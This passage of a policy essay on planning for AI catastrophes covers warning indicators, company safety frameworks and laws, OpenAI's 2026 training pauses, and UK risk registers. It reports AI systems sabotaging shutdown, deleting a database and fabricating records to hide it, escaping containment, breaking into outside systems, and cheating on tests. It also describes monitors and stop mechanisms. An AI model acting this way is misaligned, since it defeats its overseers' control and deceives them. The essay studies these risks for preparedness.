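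Lempert and colleagues reply that their method is "consistent with Bayesian theory but inverting Bayesian practice". A conventional analyst asks experts for all the probabilities first and then calculates the best policy. In robust decision making, people first look for a policy that works in most futures, and consider probabilities only for the few in which it fails. Members of a government also hold different beliefs. A minister who puts the probability of an attack at 30 per cent and one who puts it at 50 can both accept coordination, so they don't need to agree on 40 first.

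The Bayesians are right that no list of futures is neutral, and planners who claim to have made no judgements about likelihood are mistaken. But that doesn't mean they should begin by agreeing on probabilities. This argument is weakest when the decision depends on one probability that people cannot agree on. If half the ministers put the probability of an attack at 40 per cent and the other half at 70, working backwards from the decision will show them exactly where they disagree, but someone will still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

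### How little of this exists for AI

Mengesha and colleagues write that testing response capabilities across many possible futures has "yet to be applied seriously to AI". Their own pilot did not simulate how a crisis would unfold.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies. These policies tend to treat each danger separately, and have no agreed response if, for example, a cyberattack also disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, utilities and government agencies would file their planned responses to the same scenarios. Officials could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. This is only a proposal, so it provides no evidence yet of how well robust decision making works for AI.

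The greatest obstacle is probably the lack of an adequate simulation. The Colorado planners had long records of river flow and a model of the dams that could calculate Lake Mead's level month by month. Nobody has a comparable model of how a containment programme would change the behaviour of an escaped AI. If a simulation leaves out something important, running it more times won't correct the omission.

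Attacks on infrastructure would be a better place to start than loss of control, because utilities can measure how quickly they detect intruders and how long they can run their pumps by hand. For loss of control, a small table of estimated losses, openly marked as disputed, would be more honest than a large simulation. Ministers could still use it to find out which of their disagreements affect the decision.

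## Warning signs and thresholds in company policy and law

A plan that changes course depends on someone noticing when the time has come. To build that into a named pathway, planners choose an early link in the chain, find something observable that shows events have reached it, and decide who will then do what. In the attack on the water company, they could choose any of several links:

| Link in the chain | Observable sign | Who acts | What they do |
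|---|---|---|---|
| A model can break into well-protected networks | It succeeds in a test | The developer | Limits access to the model and warns utilities |
| Criminals use such models | Utilities report more break-ins | The national cyber agency | Orders urgent security updates |
| Intruders reach the pump controls | An alarm at one company | The duty engineer | Runs the pumps by hand |

When the alarm comes, there is little doubt about the danger but also little time to respond. The test result may come months before any attack, but acting on such an early sign will often look like a waste because the attack may never happen.

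A sign is useful only if it is much more common before trouble than at other times. Suppose officials see a 1 per cent chance of a serious attack next month. They know of a sign that appears before 90 per cent of serious attacks and in 5 per cent of ordinary months. (These numbers are invented.) If they see the sign, the probability of an attack rises to

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

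If the sign appeared in 80 per cent of ordinary months, seeing it would raise the probability to only 1.1 per cent. Even the better sign is a false alarm more than five times out of six, so officials should tie it to a measure that would do little harm if it proved unnecessary.

### Warning signs of loss of control

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They call a behaviour to watch for an *indicator*, and evidence that it is actually happening an *indication*. Their seven indicators are:

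- **Scheming:** an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or the people who operate it.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains tools, permissions or human help that nobody allowed it to have.
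- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it learns a goal that works in training but turns out to be the wrong one elsewhere.
- **Drift:** its safe behaviour gradually weakens after release.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say all seven have already appeared, in experiments or in ordinary use. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

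Some of the other evidence is weaker. The institute counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of AI-written files. People write insecure code too, so this sign would be common whether or not anyone was losing control of AI.

The institute also proposes a colour-coded scale. At level 0 there are no indications, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and corrective measures do not work.

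Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level currently applies, and the case of the deleted database shows how hard it would be to choose. They find deception, self-preservation and scheming in that case, which also involved concealment and real damage, all features of level 4. Yet it was one incident that people quickly contained, which suggests level 2. It is unclear whether level 4 requires all of its conditions or only some, the same ambiguity that Barrett and Baum marked "AND/OR?" in their fault trees.

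No level has a person responsible for it or a planned response, either. The separate indicators are easier to act on. For example, an unexpected network connection may mean that a model is acquiring resources, and security staff can cut the connection. They should do so early, because by level 4, the institute warns, the systems may already be in wide use.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

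The European officials in RAND's exercises lost time because they had no agreed standard for what counted as a national crisis. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response.

Three kinds of event trigger an immediate response, before anyone has found harm: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, officials ask whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe it is, and whether it crosses borders or does permanent damage. They also look for near misses that reveal a wider weakness.

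The team tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code.

Harm that builds up gradually was harder to classify. At the peak of one incident, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. European rules already require banks to add together computer failures that share a cause, and Gomez and colleagues do the same for AI incidents.

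Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A warning triggered by any such harm would stay on permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. This approach might also work for a gradual loss of control, but regulators would need a reliable baseline, and control could decline slowly enough to look normal every month.

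The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, so the exercise is better at revealing gaps than at showing that the criteria would work in a real emergency.

### What companies have promised

Holden Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get such help from it or, failing that, hold the model back. People who disagree about when or whether a model will gain this ability can still agree on what should happen if it does.

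Twelve companies had published safety frameworks with commitments of roughly this kind by late 2025. Four of the largest had set thresholds for these pathways:

| Company | Pathways with thresholds in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
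| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; models that resist their operators |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |

None of the four had a threshold for power concentration. Google DeepMind's entry was the broadest, partly because of a September 2025 update. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the update covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

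Meta's framework of February 2025 is the clearest example of turning scenarios into thresholds. The company started with catastrophic outcomes, wrote threat scenarios that could lead to them, and identified the abilities an attacker would need. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of those scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario. The word "uniquely" weakens the promise, because Meta's model would no longer be unique once a rival had released one with the same ability.

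OpenAI uses two thresholds for each pathway. Its *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

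*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Companies defined many thresholds with words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. They often said they "may consider" steps such as pausing, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

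Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the benchmark they used. They graded what companies had written down, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. The vagueness still matters to a utility or ministry that wants to know what a developer will do in a crisis.

Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training a model if it could not meet the required safety standards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones could take the lead. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. The new policy may describe more honestly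 what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to rely on.

### Which pathways the law names

Laws and official codes now name some of the same pathways. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's Code of Practice, two American state laws and China's emergency planning.

| Rules | Dangers named | Reporting or grading of incidents |
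|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Expert help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
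| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Catastrophic misuse; loss of control | 72 hours |
| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Ten categories of security incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models | Four levels of severity |

The EU Code comes closest to scenario planning. Companies that sign it agree to write scenarios for each major risk they identify. They also define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. Authorities could use those forecasts to prepare early. The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

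California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to keep the commitments in them vague.

SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Three separate attacks on water supplies that each killed 30 people might never reach it. An attack that criminals directed closely might not count either, because the law's definition covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Gomez and colleagues add that the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable incident only once it has caused harm, when the best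 opportunity to respond may have passed. The one clear exception they found is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

China's guidelines cover prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. A separate, non-binding Chinese framework names weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, but Zhang and colleagues find that China's regulations mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed voluntary "yellow lines", which trigger stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every leading developer to have such a policy. They compare these policies to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so others would still have to handle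 much of the emergency response.

None of these rules lists a seizure of power by a developer's leaders or by a government. Incident reports would be a poor defence against one if the officials who received them were involved. Rules that apply only after an incident are also poorly suited to a gradual loss of control.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI tested its own thresholds in August 2026. It defines a model as having Critical cyber capability if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

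On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

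OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and an operating system.

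This is the clearest case of a trigger set in advance. OpenAI had defined the threshold before it had a model that might cross it, and acted 25 days before it was sure the model had. Treating "we cannot rule it out" as a crossing is sensible when a test might miss an ability. But someone still had to decide whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as "many" systems.

The response required even more judgement, because the framework says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra's refusals and the other safeguards were good enough for release, but another company could have seen the same results and decided to wait.

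Britain's AI Security Institute later provided independent evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access. The results support OpenAI's rating, but they came out on 1 December, too late to trigger precautions before GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

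Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Once models solve a test every time, it can no longer measure how much better the next model is. A company that ties its promises to a particular test needs a harder one ready before that happens.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it does not show that the model would never cheat. If there had been 100 independent tests (an invented number), a model that cheated 3 per cent of the time would still have had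 about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰). Astra could also have behaved well only because it detected the test.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause began with an incident that its thresholds had not prevented. During internal tests of cyber abilities, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The framework's duty to have safeguards in place during development did not yet apply to these models, because Astra, the only model with a Critical rating, was not involved.

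OpenAI stopped some research immediately, then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons, and says the company needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. OpenAI chose the length of the pause at the time.

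The pause led to a much better trigger. Automated monitors now watch training and testing for signs that a model is crossing a security boundary, and they alert the safety, security and research teams when they find a likely serious violation. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule has an observable sign, an owner, a deadline and an action, and the default is to pause when staff are unsure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Part of the system relies on models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal their real goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

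A month later OpenAI had to pause again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that a mechanism for stopping it failed. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that the company had disclosed other cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission.

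The 30-minute rule called only for pausing the activity concerned, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision about when to restart entirely to the company's judgement. An if-then commitment needs a condition for ending a pause as well as for starting one, because otherwise commercial pressure can lead a company to decide sooner that its safeguards are adequate.

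The failed stop mechanism also shows why the response to a trigger needs to be rehearsed. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes what OpenAI had changed by November. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet during training, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had a standard for release, but outsiders could not check how far short of it the model fell.

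According to Amodei, no incident preceded Anthropic's delay in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had still seen no need to slow down in August. The change looks like a new judgement rather than the result of a published threshold. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is closer to an if-then commitment, since it applies to every frontier model.

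| Decision | What prompted it | Trigger or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August | Tests could not rule out Critical capability | Trigger set in advance, with judgement about the safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible rating | Mostly judgement |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A model escaped its training environment | Mostly judgement |
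| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Safety tests before release | A standard whose details outsiders could not check |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident | Judgement |

This sample is small and relies largely on the companies' own accounts. But companies relied heavily on judgement in 2026, and it sometimes led them to do more than their rules required. Outsiders could not have predicted these decisions, though, and a different chief executive might not have made them. The incidents did leave OpenAI with better triggers, which will be useful as long as the next incident resembles the earlier ones.

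### If rivals carry on

If one company stops at its own threshold, a rival may still cross it. Companies set different thresholds, so one may treat a cyber ability as a reason to stop while another has no rule about it. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold without them. If several companies had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their safeguards.

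Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals in September, though agreement might be difficult. If five companies agreed to stop at the same threshold, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word, all five would stop only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice their decisions would influence one another, so a company that could see the others stopping would be more likely to stop too.

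Vague thresholds make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could avoid a shared climate disaster only if they collectively contributed enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Companies that each have a private idea of "severe" risk are in a similar position. A shared test with a published limit would help, provided an outsider ran it.

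Even a shared threshold would not settle who responds once a model has done damage elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs, and have the least incentive to report them. A hospital or a water company may see the harm without knowing that a model caused it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers when its staff should pause a model, but pausing it does not remove an intruder from another company's network.

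The rules would not cover some events. Mengesha's example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. Such a model may not be able to do much, but the developer cannot be sure. The company frameworks he examined had no explicit trigger for this situation, so the developer's staff would have to decide whether to declare an emergency while the model was already running somewhere else.

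## Catastrophes missing from the list

A catastrophe can surprise an organisation that plans by named pathway if nobody named it or if it takes an unexpected form. Britain's pandemic preparations are a well-documented example. The former judge Heather Hallett examined them in *Module 1 report* (2024) for the public inquiry into Covid-19, which she chairs.

### One scenario for every pandemic

From 2005 until Covid-19, British officials considered an influenza pandemic the most serious civil emergency the country faced. They put the chance at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century, and thought one might kill 750,000 people.

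The number of deaths came from a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the challenging but plausible version of a risk that British planners use to stand for the whole risk. They had two for human infectious diseases:

| Assessment | Deaths from an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

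In 2013 the health department's expert committee advised that a new infectious disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate how bad it would be. The department still based the smaller scenario on figures from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, so influenza was the only disease in the assessments that could spread through the whole population.

Using one scenario for many risks saves work, and does no harm if the risks all need the same response. British officials thought this was true of pandemics. The health department wrote its 2011 strategy for influenza but expected to adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an approach known as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

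Before Covid-19, neither of Britain's two outbreak scenarios gave planners a reason to prepare for large-scale contact tracing. In the influenza scenario, half the population would fall ill whatever the government did, so the plan was to cope with the deaths. In the other, basic contact tracing would end the outbreak after about 2,000 cases. Covid-19 fell between the two. Britain had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly, and no plans for large-scale border screening or quarantine.

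Hallett found five major flaws in how officials had assessed risks:

- They relied too much on one scenario and on how likely it was.
- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.
- They paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, could cause others.
- They neglected long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment of risks to what the country could actually do about them.

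Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that assuming a pandemic could not be stopped was a significantly bigger error than preparing for the wrong disease. His argument is plausible, because a serious plan to stop influenza would have needed some of the same tools as a plan to stop Covid-19, whereas a second plan for coping with mass deaths would not have. He did have a reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, though he had been in charge of it for 18 months. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with him, because he thought the government also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

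### Would more scenarios have helped?

From 2016 to 2020, Katharine Hammond ran the office that produced the assessments. She told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her office used scenarios to work out which response capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting those capabilities quickly when something else happened. It did not have enough staff to develop many pandemic scenarios.

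Hammond was right that planners have to stop somewhere. But a third scenario would have covered the gap, and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had recently caused serious outbreaks. Hallett concludes that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, though she knew by then which disease had come, and she accepts that experts throughout the Western world had called influenza the greatest danger. A third scenario also would not have guaranteed a better response, since America had a hurricane scenario before Katrina and still responded badly.

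Hallett recommended that the British governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. Hallett also recommended that they consider how to prevent emergencies, how risks combine, and what the country can do.

The UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario and said its departments already had to write several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building response capabilities that it could use in many kinds of emergency. This is close to Hammond's defence of the old system. The argument holds only if the worst case requires every capability that other cases require, which was not true of the influenza scenario.

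British planners had listed pandemics as a danger but had considered too few versions of one. A government that adds "loss of control of an AI" to its list could make the same mistake. It might write one scenario in which nobody can stop a superintelligent AI, and another in which a coding assistant deletes a database and engineers restore it the next day. Neither scenario would give officials a reason to prepare for an AI that has spread through thousands of computer networks but that they could still contain with enough skilled people.

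### How AI can fall off a risk register

A *risk register* is a list of dangers, usually with a score for the likelihood and impact of each. Whoever compiles one needs rules for what to leave out, and some of those rules work badly for AI.

A catastrophe may be missing from the list because it falls below a minimum likelihood. In 2014 and 2016, British officials excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. In 2019 the minimum was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. Both minimums are low enough to include many AI catastrophes. For example, the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent chance of extinction by AI is about 1 in 4,000 over five years if the risk is spread evenly. Officials could exclude extinction by AI only if they thought it much less likely than these fairly sceptical forecasters do, or expected the danger to come later.

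A minimum probability can also exclude a danger that planners have divided too finely. Suppose a type of AI attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring within five years, and officials split it into 20 equally likely versions. Each version has a 1 in 40,000 chance, so the 2014 rule would exclude all of them from the register. Officials who follow Hallett's advice to consider more versions should therefore apply the minimum to the whole danger before they divide it.

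The period over which officials judge likelihood matters too. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (July 2026), officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious threats over two, because those threats change faster. They give each risk a likelihood score from 1 to 5. A chance of 1 to 5 per cent scores 3, and 5 to 25 per cent scores 4.

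It isn't clear whether an AI that deliberately evades its developer is a malicious threat or an accident. Officials assess malicious threats over two years and accidents over five. If the chance of losing control of such an AI is 2 per cent every year, it is 9.6 per cent over five years, which scores 4, and 4 per cent over two years, which scores 3. The same danger would therefore look less urgent if officials called it malicious.

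Both periods are too short for some preparations. If officials expected a danger to begin in 2034, they would give it almost no chance of occurring by 2031. But if preventing it took ten years of research, they would already be late starting.

British planners also leave "highly unlikely extremes" out of the reasonable worst case. This keeps plans affordable, but someone has to decide which extremes are too unlikely, and experts disagree greatly about AI. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article on the Australian policy site The Strategist, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10 to 20 per cent. If British officials accepted this figure and considered the impact catastrophic, this risk would get the same scores as a pandemic caused by an unknown disease. An official who thought the chance was one in a million could leave it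 out.

### A danger without an emergency plan

The British government distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic risks, which do damage over many years. It classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses chronic risks by a different method. Officials responsible for acute risks must consider how AI could make them worse, and the 2026 register has a new entry for cyberattacks on water infrastructure. A water company can therefore find the danger it faces in the register, but the register treats AI as something that makes other emergencies worse.

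This classification affects who prepares, because chronic risks do not get the internal plans that the government writes for each acute risk with a catastrophic impact. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) describes these plans, which set out who does what and when the centre of government should take over. The UK Government confirmed in March 2026 that it had drafted one for every such acute risk.

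Jarvis (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, that the science department includes loss of control in a separate register of AI risks. Some sensitive scenarios are also missing from the public national register, so secret plans may exist, but hospitals and utilities cannot prepare for scenarios they have not seen.

The government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. Less than two months later, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's own AI Security Institute had all reported incidents that summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators had not intended. In October the government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).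 It did not have to wait for a new register to act, but anyone who relied on the July edition was soon out of date.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some dangers do not fit a named pathway because no particular event turns them into a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the systems that run society even if AI improves only step by step and no AI seizes power. Companies might replace workers with AI, and officials might let it make decisions, for good reasons each time. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies, for example, would depend less on its citizens and might listen to them less. Eventually people might no longer be able to make their institutions serve them.

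Planners can name this danger and find signposts for it, such as how much tax comes from people's work or how many official decisions no person reviews. Deciding when to act is difficult because no single year's figures would look like an emergency. A government could set a threshold in advance, for example by requiring a parliamentary review once AI decides a tenth of welfare claims without human review. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but people would at least have to discuss the change before it became normal.

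Making someone responsible for gradual disempowerment is harder. Britain has no AI-specific law and regulates AI separately in each field that uses it, according to a 2026 House of Lords Library briefing. A finance ministry might therefore notice falling revenue from wage taxes, and a labour ministry might notice fewer jobs, but neither would be responsible for the combined effect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the national register to give particular teams responsibility for risks that cross departments. A team responsible for gradual disempowerment would need the authority to question policies that each department thought were working well.

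The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists 26 chronic risks and is a natural place for such dangers. But in it, the minister responsible promised a new edition only by the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. That may be soon enough for climate change, but AI could alter many workplaces before then.

The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks a democracy would not tolerate AI making most voters much poorer. He observes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that dislike of AI unites voters of both main American parties. This is a good reason to expect resistance, but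 it assumes voters can still change policy, which is the power Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The disagreement is therefore about whether the backlash would come before voters lose that power.

Experts do not regard slow harms as remote. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for five risks even with precautions, and these included inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. However, the survey's threshold for catastrophe was far lower than a permanent loss of human influence.

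### Catastrophe without a single cause

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes what he considers a typical way for AI to end in disaster. In his story, developers can control AI well enough for it to give a country or company a great advantage, but nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence arrives six months to three years after AI that transforms the economy, and at least three companies are within six months of one another.

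In the period Hobbhahn describes, accidents are common, but none seems bad enough to justify stopping. Everyone is under pressure, and several dangers become serious at about the same time. Countries might go to war over AI, someone might use it to cause a pandemic, a company or country might seize power, or an AI might escape human control. Hobbhahn cannot say which would happen first, and he compares the situation to the beginning of the First World War.

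Most of the endings in Hobbhahn's story are already on planners' lists, though he finds the story unsatisfying because readers can't tell from it which problem to work on. The lists are more likely to omit the possibility that two of these endings happen in the same month. A government with only one team that can examine AI models could not send it to a power company and a biological laboratory at once. Planners can look for such conflicts by comparing the plans for two pathways and marking every person, building and supplier that appears in both.

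At least one of Hobbhahn's assumptions was too pessimistic. He thought it extremely unlikely that any leading company would pause voluntarily, but OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model. These pauses were short, so they weaken his story but don't refute it.

Barak reaches a similar conclusion. He divides bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up. He expects AI to turn out well, but guesses that if it doesn't, the cause will be a hot mess.

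He describes this category as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", which are very different problems. When several known dangers combine, planners can study each one and look for connections between them, but they can't study a danger that nobody has thought of.

Barak's guess may also depend on how he divides the possibilities. Most disasters have several causes. A historian could call the water company's disaster a mess, even though an engineer could map its causes in advance with a fault tree. A catastrophe with many causes is harder to trace than one with a single cause, but planners can still trace parts of it.

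| Harm | Can planners name it? | What could they watch? | Who could own it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Taxes on people's work, official decisions that nobody reviews | A new team with authority across departments |
| Catastrophe through chaos | Yes, as several known dangers at once | Serious incidents close together, rivals with equally capable AI | The head of government's crisis staff |
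| "Hot mess" | Only as a broad category | Job losses, falling public trust, sudden reversals of AI policy | Nobody for the whole, existing ministries for the parts |

### When one crisis sets off another

Barak gives an example of how a mess might develop. People blame AI for large job losses and oppose new data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The American government panics and restricts new models to national security and the developers' own research. China hears rumours of powerful secret models and starts its own secret programme. Finally, one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

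Only the last step is a catastrophe, and the government's response to the attack contributes more to the war than the attack does. A planner who considered only terrorist misuse might have counted the new restrictions as a success.

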